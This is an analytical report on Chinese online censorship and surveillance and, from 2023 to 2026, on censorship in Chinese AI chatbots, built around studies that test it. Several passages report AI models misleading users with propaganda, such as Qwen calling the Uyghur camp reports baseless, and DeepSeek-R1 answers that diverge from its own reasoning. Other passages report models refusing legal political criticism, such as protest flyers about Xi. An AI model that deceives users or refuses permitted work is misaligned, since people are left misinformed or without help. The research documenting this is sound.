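Datt and Cook correctly expected more penalties over the discussion of history, especially around the party's centenary in July 2021. In May the CAC said it had ordered the deletion of at least two million posts for insulting martyrs or for "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that it rejects. On June 1 a Nanjing court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison for two Weibo posts, as Freedom House's *CCP's Insecure Centennial, Apple Daily Erased, Globalizing Censorship* (2021) reported. Nine days later the legislature banned "slander" of soldiers. In October Weibo closed the account of Luo Changping, who had two million followers, after police arrested him for mocking soldiers portrayed in a film, according to Deng and Qu of the *South China Morning Post*. The forecast was a safe one, though, because a law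 against defaming martyrs had taken effect in March and in April the CAC had opened a hotline for reporting offenders.

They also expected the authorities to enforce the new codes against individuals, and the rules for self-media were certainly enforced. According to Freedom House's *Hong Kong Digital Rights, Taliban Takeover, US Firms Censoring for CCP* (2021), WeChat permanently banned the accounts of LGBT+ student groups across China in July 2021 and cited the February rules in its notice. Deng and Qu reported that the regulator closed or suspended more than 20,000 influential accounts that year, though for many reasons.

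The evidence about celebrities is less clear. In August 2021 Chinese platforms removed the actress Zhao Wei's name from cast lists and took down some of her films. Internet companies confirmed receiving requests to censor her, but nobody said why, according to Freedom House's *China vs. Taiwan Internet Freedom, Hong Kong Doxing Law, India Media Hacked* (2021). The censorship may have had nothing to do with the performers' code. The forecast also included journalists losing their press cards and party officials facing discipline for what they said. The bulletin's review of the year gives no example of either, so that part of the forecast can't be judged.

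Datt and Cook's third forecast was that the two drafts would pass smoothly in the "coming months". Freedom House's *Beijing Olympics, 2021 In Review, CCP Global Public Opinion Manipulation Strategies* (2022) lists neither draft among the laws and regulations of 2021, so the forecast seems not to have come true in that time. The bulletin doesn't show whether the drafts passed later, or with how much debate.

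Finally, they expected new rules for podcasts and for audio apps like Clubhouse. Thousands of Chinese users had discussed Xinjiang and Taiwan on Clubhouse, an American app, before the authorities blocked it in February 2021. The prediction took 14 months to come true. In June 2022 two government bodies issued a code of conduct for online hosts, including podcasters, according to Freedom House's *Countering CCP Transnational Repression, Virus App Misuse, Hong Kong Press Barred* (2022). The code forbids content that "weakens, distorts, or denies" the party's leadership and tells hosts not to waste food. It regulates the hosts' behavior more than the apps.

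### How companies did the work

In 2021 Weibo users worked out how part of the platform's censorship was organized after one censor boasted online about reporting somebody. Weibo recruits active users as supervisors and gives them verified status and money. They apparently have to file 500 reports a month, 90 percent of which must be "well-founded". According to Weibo, 840 active supervisors filed an average of 4,472 reports each in July 2021, or about 144 a day per supervisor. Together they filed nearly 3.8 million reports that month, in addition to whatever the software caught.

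Companies also wrote rules that went further than the state's. In June 2021, Tencent banned content including tattoos and fortune telling from WeChat's video section. Staff could also miss sensitive content because they didn't know what to look for. On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the shopping app Xiaohongshu asked its Weibo followers what the date was. The company's Weibo account was soon unavailable. Freedom House blamed the mistake on decades of censorship.

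In 2021 regulators fined the social platforms Weibo, Douban and Zhihu for "illegal" content, and that December they had Douban's app removed from app stores. They also issued rules for recommendation algorithms, which came before the rules for generative AI. In June 2022 the CAC published draft rules that would have required companies to review every social media post before publication. Freedom House thought strict enforcement was unlikely, given the billions of posts involved, and read the draft as a sign that officials were dissatisfied with the companies' efforts.

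### Golden shares

A golden share is usually a stake of about 1 percent, which would ordinarily give its owner almost no influence over a company, but it comes with special rights, typically a board seat and a veto over important decisions such as who oversees content moderation. The veto lets the state stop an appointment or a policy beforehand instead of fining the company after something has gone wrong. Some experts thought officials preferred golden shares to the heavy fines that had shaken the industry, according to Freedom House's *Beijing's impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba "golden shares"* (2023).

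In January 2023 a government entity bought stakes in two Alibaba subsidiaries, one of which oversees the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. Someone named Zhou Mo joined the board as part of the deal. A CAC official has the same name, which suggests but doesn't prove that they are the same person. The evidence about ByteDance is stronger, because the *Financial Times* obtained documents and bylaws that set out the state's rights at one of its Beijing subsidiaries. State entities also had golden shares in Weibo and Kuaishou by early 2023, and were reportedly discussing one with Tencent. It is unclear how many companies the state holds golden shares in now.

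### Two leaks from Shanghai

In late 2020 hackers got into a Shanghai police database with watch lists of 25,000 people. Those listed included Uyghurs, petitioners, people with histories of drug use or mental illness, and foreigners, among them executives with access to sensitive technology. Dirks and Cook had found much the same groups in police notices about "key individuals" in 2019, so the leak strongly supports their account. The database held more than 1.1 million items under the code name "uyghur terrorist". It also described how police monitored and questioned thousands of Uyghurs, including children as young as five. Experts believed that the records fed into Skynet, a national camera program.

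A much larger leak followed in July 2022, when a hacker tried to sell what was supposedly a Shanghai police database on one billion people. It reportedly had names, addresses, identity numbers, criminal records and a label for any "key person". Shanghai has only about 25 million residents, so most of the records, if genuine, must be about people elsewhere. The government never confirmed the leak, but censors blocked searches about it and Premier Li Keqiang told government institutions that week to "defend information security", so officials probably took it seriously.

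### Standards for sorting people by ethnicity

IPVM, a video surveillance research firm, reported in March 2021 that large Chinese camera companies, including Dahua and Hikvision, had helped draft police surveillance standards. The standards set out how systems should record personal attributes, including ethnicity. One standard, due to take effect that May, divided skin color into five categories.

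Police in Sanmenxia had already tested such a system by 2019, and in November 2020 IPVM had described code in Dahua's software for recognizing Uyghurs by their physical features. The standards don't show how accurate the software was, but they suggest that ethnic classification was becoming a normal product requirement rather than just an experiment in a few cities.

### When the health code turned red

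Health codes began as a way to control COVID-19. In early 2020 the payment app Alipay worked with the city of Hangzhou on a feature that assessed a person's health risk. People scanned a code at the entrance to a market or apartment building and needed a satisfactory result to get in. About 200 cities were using it by March. The *New York Times* found that the feature automatically shared data with the police.

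The criteria could be very broad. In November 2021 more than 82,000 people in Chengdu received messages calling them "time-space companions" of an infected person. This meant that their phones had been within 800 meters of that person for more than ten minutes in the previous two weeks. A circle with that radius covers about two square kilometers, so many of them had probably never been in the same building as the infected person.

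In June 2022, authorities in Zhengzhou used health codes to restrict the movement of bank customers who might travel to the city to withdraw money or protest. A local bank had frozen millions in deposits, and the customers found that their codes had turned red. Many people on Weibo asked who was in charge of changing the codes and argued that this couldn't be a data error, according to Reddy (2022) in *Conversations in Chinese Media*. A random error was indeed unlikely to affect only one bank's customers. State media presented the case as an isolated local abuse, although human rights activists had reported unexplained red codes the year before. Cook had predicted in December 2020 that the state would make more use of such data for political persecution.

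### The "AI-powered loyalty test"

The July 2022 issue of the bulletin also covers an artificial intelligence institute in Hefei, Anhui Province, whose researchers said they had developed a tool to measure party members' loyalty. The tool apparently combined a polygraph with readings of facial expressions, brain waves and skin to assess a person's "mastery of ideological and political education". The institute deleted its announcement after a public outcry.

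The institute advertised a loyalty test, but only the announcement is known to have existed. There are no published results and no evidence that the party used the tool on its members. Even a working version might have measured only how closely people paid attention to political lessons, and a disloyal member could pay close attention too. Freedom House wrote that the researchers "claim" to have such a tool, but the label "AI-powered loyalty test" in the list of headlines makes it sound like a finished product.

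A more worrying report came from Xinjiang a year earlier, when an anonymous software engineer told the BBC that police were testing emotion-recognition software on Uyghur detainees shackled to chairs. The report rests on one person's word, but it describes actual use. Freedom House noted that many consider such software pseudoscience, but it could still harm detainees if the police believed the results.

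### What Chinese users objected to

In a survey by a Chinese think tank in December 2019, 80 percent of respondents were worried about privacy and facial recognition. Guo Bing, a university professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to scan their faces. In November 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data and pay him modest compensation, the first ruling of its kind in China. Hangzhou also drafted a law against facial recognition in residential areas. In Beijing the artist Deng Yufeng led volunteers along a 0.7-mile route with 89 security cameras. The group took two hours, crouching and ducking to avoid being seen.

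Legal scholars wanted limits on health codes as well. Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing about technology in his newsletter *ChinAI*, relayed interviews from the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*. In one, Lao Dongyan argued for deleting the data after a month. In another, Xu Ke said people had accepted the codes as a compromise and that life should return to normal once the epidemic eased.

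In 2021 people complained about a police anti-fraud app, which some had to install to enter their own apartment buildings. It asked for facial data and 29 permissions, including access to the camera and microphone. When headlines that Shanghai would make visitors register online caused an outcry, the city government said registration was voluntary. WeChat promised to stop reading users' photo albums after a blogger showed that it did so even when the app wasn't in use.

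The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Freedom House considered parts of China's new data laws a genuine response to public demand, but noted that exemptions in the laws let the police keep running their surveillance systems.

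## 2023 to 2026: censorship in AI chatbots

By February 2023, ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, had attracted tens of millions of users within months. That month's issue of Freedom House's bulletin opens with the essay "Beijing's Censors Could Shape the Future of AI-Generated Content" by Cook, then a senior advisor at the organization. She expected Chinese censorship to affect Chinese chatbots and thought it might affect foreign ones too.

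### Two ways for censorship to get into a model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Cook described two ways censorship can enter such a system. Censors may already have shaped the training data, the text or images the model learns from, or developers may add their own restrictions.

Cook's evidence on training data came from Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts's *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), which compared word embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with others trained on Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

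According to Cook's summary, software based on Wikipedia rated "election" and "democracy" positively or linked them to words like "stability". Software based on Baidu Baike linked "democracy" to words like "chaos" and rated "surveillance" and "CCP" positively. These associations and ratings came from the encyclopedias' text, so nobody had to program them. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of deletion, because the two encyclopedias also have different writers.

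Cook's example of added restrictions was ERNIE-ViLG, a 2022 Baidu program that makes pictures from written descriptions. *MIT Technology Review* found that it produced no images of Tiananmen Square or Chinese leaders and rejected terms like "revolution" and "climb walls", slang for getting past the Great Firewall. Baidu said it had used training data from around the world, so Cook concluded that its developers must have created the gaps. She was probably right, especially about the rejected words. But Baidu could also have removed pictures from the data before training, in which case the two routes overlap.

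The difference matters most outside China. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that company's service, while every copy of the model keeps whatever it learned in training.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on August 15, 2023, six months after Cook's essay. Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University summarize them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms "the nation's image". Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content, and retrain models that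 produce it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release.

"Lawful" training data also excludes material that the authorities have censored, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). If so, the rules call for both kinds of censorship that Cook described. An institute under the industry ministry has developed a safety test with 400,000 Chinese prompts, some of which check for political correctness.

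The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing process in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. It reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had become better at blocking sensitive content.

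### Where Chinese chatbots block questions

Cook expected companies to censor their chatbots but thought the censorship would sometimes fail. The founder of ChatYuan, a chatbot inside WeChat, had told reporters that it would "filter certain keywords". Cook wondered what Baidu's forthcoming ERNIE Bot would say if a user asked it to discuss democracy from the perspective of Liu Xiaobo, and who would face penalties if it answered well.

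In the bulletin's March 2023 issue, Freedom House cited a *Wall Street Journal* test in which several Chinese chatbots refused to answer questions about Xi Jinping. Chinese internet users were already joking about "ChatCCP". Regulators had told Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to stop offering access to ChatGPT.

The most detailed study of the filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, including Xiao Qiang of China Digital Times. In March 2025 they asked five services 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic to their own browser so they could compare what a company's server sent with what appeared on the screen.

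A service can block at three points:

1. It can reject the question before doing anything else.
2. It can stop during or after a web search, before it writes an answer.
3. It can start answering and then cut off or erase the text.

When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content instead.

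| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Question (89%) |

Cook was right that the censorship sometimes slips. Services that rejected a question nearly always did so on all five attempts, but they blocked answers inconsistently. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, only 29 had blocks on every attempt. The model words its reply differently each time, so an answer to the same question can get through on one attempt and be blocked on the next.

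These results are direct evidence of filters outside the model, since the model had often already written the forbidden answer. They don't measure what the model had learned to avoid, so Doubao's low count doesn't mean its answers were uncensored. The versions tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 Max, are old now, though a company can keep its filter when it replaces the model.

### What the models themselves have learned

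Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, ERNIE Bot 32 percent, and ChatGLM 10 percent. The foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

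Chinese and foreign models differed less clearly in how often they gave wrong answers. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8 percent, within the foreign models' range of 6 to 10 percent. In one of the more bizarre errors, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

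Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, which should have prevented most refusals if censored Chinese training text were the main cause. The models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. These results suggest that developers' deliberate choices matter more than the training text, but they don't show whether developers applied those choices through later training or a filter.

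Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the 2023 rules took effect, which could explain its low refusal rate. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the result. All the models date from 2023 except DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested in 2025.

In newer experiments, Liu and colleagues kept a request the same but changed the country it concerned, and Chinese models refused substantially more often when the country was China. The models also refused more often when a request would help people organize, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. The 2013 Harvard study found a similar pattern in deletions on Chinese social media, though the models also refused some criticism unrelated to organizing.

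Downloadable models make it easier to separate the effects of training from those of filters, because a copy on someone's own computer doesn't go through the company's servers. Running DeepSeek this way avoids much of the censorship in its official app, but some bias remains, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The China Media Project, an independent research group, found that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek produced the claim that Taiwan had been "part of China since ancient times", as Lingua Sinica reported in *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit*.

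*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues from the same group, tested models from ten companies, some of which had built their products on Chinese models. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for the report. In *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, a 2026 post in her newsletter, UnderReported China, Cook wrote that none of the ten was completely free of Chinese "information guidance". Kimi's online and downloadable versions behaved differently, so filters and training probably both affect the answers.

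Cook's summary is less careful about models' descriptions of themselves. A researcher prompted Qwen3 to list five principles for answering a question about China's reputation, including "Avoid any negative or critical statements". Cook calls such lists the models' "internal instructions". The list may reflect Qwen3's training, but it doesn't prove that Alibaba wrote those rules, because a model can also generate a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its own behavior.

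Counting refusals also misses much of the censorship. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek-R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, and fewer than 2 percent got no answer. Over 11 percent of the answers didn't match the question or the model's own visible reasoning. Reporters Without Borders ran more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. It found that DeepSeek refused more often than ERNIE and Qwen, which gave longer and sometimes completely misleading answers. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". Users who don't already know about the camps might believe such an answer, which is harder to recognize as censorship than a refusal.

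### Chinese state media in foreign models

Third, Cook asked whether AI tools trained on all available Chinese text would favor the party, even if foreign companies built them. Her main example was Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which had just added ChatGPT's technology. In December 2021 Citizen Lab had tested the searches that Bing suggests as people type. It found statistically significant censorship in Chinese-language suggestions for users in North America, and some in English-language suggestions in the United States. Microsoft said it had fixed a misconfiguration, but Citizen Lab still found anomalies in May 2022.

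Microsoft also runs a censored Bing in China, so rules meant for China had probably spread to the global service. That is a serious fault, but it is little evidence about training data. The bulletin's next issue included a more relevant test, in which Radio Free Asia's Asia Fact Check Lab found that ChatGPT's answers about Xinjiang and Tiananmen varied between English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Freedom House attributed the differences to the party's dominance of simplified Chinese text online, a plausible but untested explanation.

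Yang and Roberts later tested it with Waight and other colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

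They then further trained Llama 2, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the change came from Chinese text in general.

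Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Human raters who didn't know which was which found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the rate was about 50 percent, as expected by chance.

These findings strongly support Cook's suspicion, especially about propaganda. The evidence on censorship is weaker because the researchers measured the state text that was present, not the critical text that censors had removed. They also couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data. GPT-3.5 and the other models in the main tests are old, but the researchers repeated three of their six studies with the newest models available at publication and got similar results.

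The problem could be worse in smaller languages. State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), although those state media may not all be Chinese.

Foreign models can also restrict criticism of Beijing for a reason that Cook didn't anticipate. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, including DeepSeek, for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about freer ones, according to *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The tests took place in Australia,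 where the flyers would have been legal. Some models cited local laws, so excessive caution seems a likelier cause than Chinese propaganda.

### AI-generated propaganda

Cook also expected pro-Beijing actors to use AI for disinformation. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had asked ChatGPT to write about Xinjiang and the origins of COVID-19 as a Chinese official would, and the results closely resembled party propaganda. ChatGPT could therefore produce propaganda when asked, but ordinary users would probably have received more balanced answers.

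Graphika, a firm that investigates online influence campaigns, had found videos from a fictitious outlet called Wolf News in which AI-generated presenters criticized American gun violence. Graphika first took the presenters for paid actors, then traced them to a British website that sells avatars, mostly for advertising. A network of fake accounts known as Spamouflage spread the videos, which had few viewers and many mistakes in English.

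Cook's forecast came true, though it was a fairly safe one because Wolf News was already online. OpenAI later found Chinese operators using ChatGPT to attack the dissident Cai Xia and to write anti-American articles in Spanish for Latin American media, according to Human Rights in China's *Beijing Exploits Western AI to Wage Global Information Warfare*. This confirms that the operators used the technology but doesn't show whether it persuaded many people.

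### The end of the bulletin

The bulletin continued under Yaqiu Wang, who held Cook's former post of research director by its last months. Her lead article in the penultimate issue, Freedom House's *Hong Kong issued bounties on prodemocracy activists* (2025), is about WeChat. In 2019 Cook had advised people abroad to ask whether they really needed the app. Wang stressed that many Chinese emigrants can't stop using it, because their relatives in China use nothing else. She opposed a ban and wanted Congress to question Tencent's executives in public.

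The bulletin's final issue is dated January 31, 2025, eleven days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, and its headline describes DeepSeek as "shadowed by censorship". Freedom House now refers to the bulletin in the past tense and doesn't say why it ended.

### DeepSeek abroad

Cook started UnderReported China in August 2024. Her early 2026 post there, *China's DeepSeek*, examines where people were using the chatbot. She wrote it after hearing on a podcast that DeepSeek was the default chatbot on Huawei phones, even outside China. The post draws on a Microsoft map that put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Cook counted 57 countries with a share of at least 6 percent, 26 of which Freedom House rated "Free" or "Partly Free".

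Cook worried that a default chatbot on cheap phones could sway opinion before elections in countries such as Kenya and Peru. The map supports her point about reach, but it doesn't measure how often people ask DeepSeek about politics or whether they believe the answers. Microsoft also sells competing AI services, and Cook read many of the figures from the map's shading. She noted that Xiaomi and Oppo, which sell far more phones abroad than Huawei, seemed to prefer Google's Gemini for foreign customers.

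ChinaFile found little sign that censorship deterred users. Three Chinese developers were consistently among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the second half of 2025. Of the 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users, 22 were Chinese, and 19 of those had most of their users outside China. One Reddit user said that China's "internal matters are not mine". Businesses mostly want a model to answer questions like "Where is my order?"

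The evidence on American companies' use of Chinese models is mixed. An investor at the venture capital firm a16z said that 80 percent of the startups approaching it used a Chinese open-source model. Ramp, a financial services firm with more than 50,000 business customers, estimated that 0.1 percent of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a company that downloads a free model doesn't need a subscription. Neither figure shows how many more customers the Chinese companies would have without censorship.

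Free downloads also make the influence harder to see. Cook reported in her second post on Chinese AI that developers had built about 2,800 other models on Alibaba's Qwen family by late 2025, including a legal research platform in Brazil and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. The slant can extend beyond Chinese politics. When Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, the chatbot gave a vague reply and added that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue". The nonprofit Policy Genome found DeepSeek largely accurate about the war in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or were misleading.

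In 2023 Cook called for pressure on Chinese companies to explain how they moderate AI content, higher standards from their foreign competitors, and independent testing. The testing has happened, but the companies remain secretive. DeepSeek and Baidu didn't answer when Reporters Without Borders asked about their data and moderation. By 2026 Cook also wanted public funding for retrained versions of Chinese models, and regular audits of influential AI systems from every country. She proposed that developers disclose which model an application is built on, so that someone using the Brazilian legal platform, for example, would know that it runs on Qwen.
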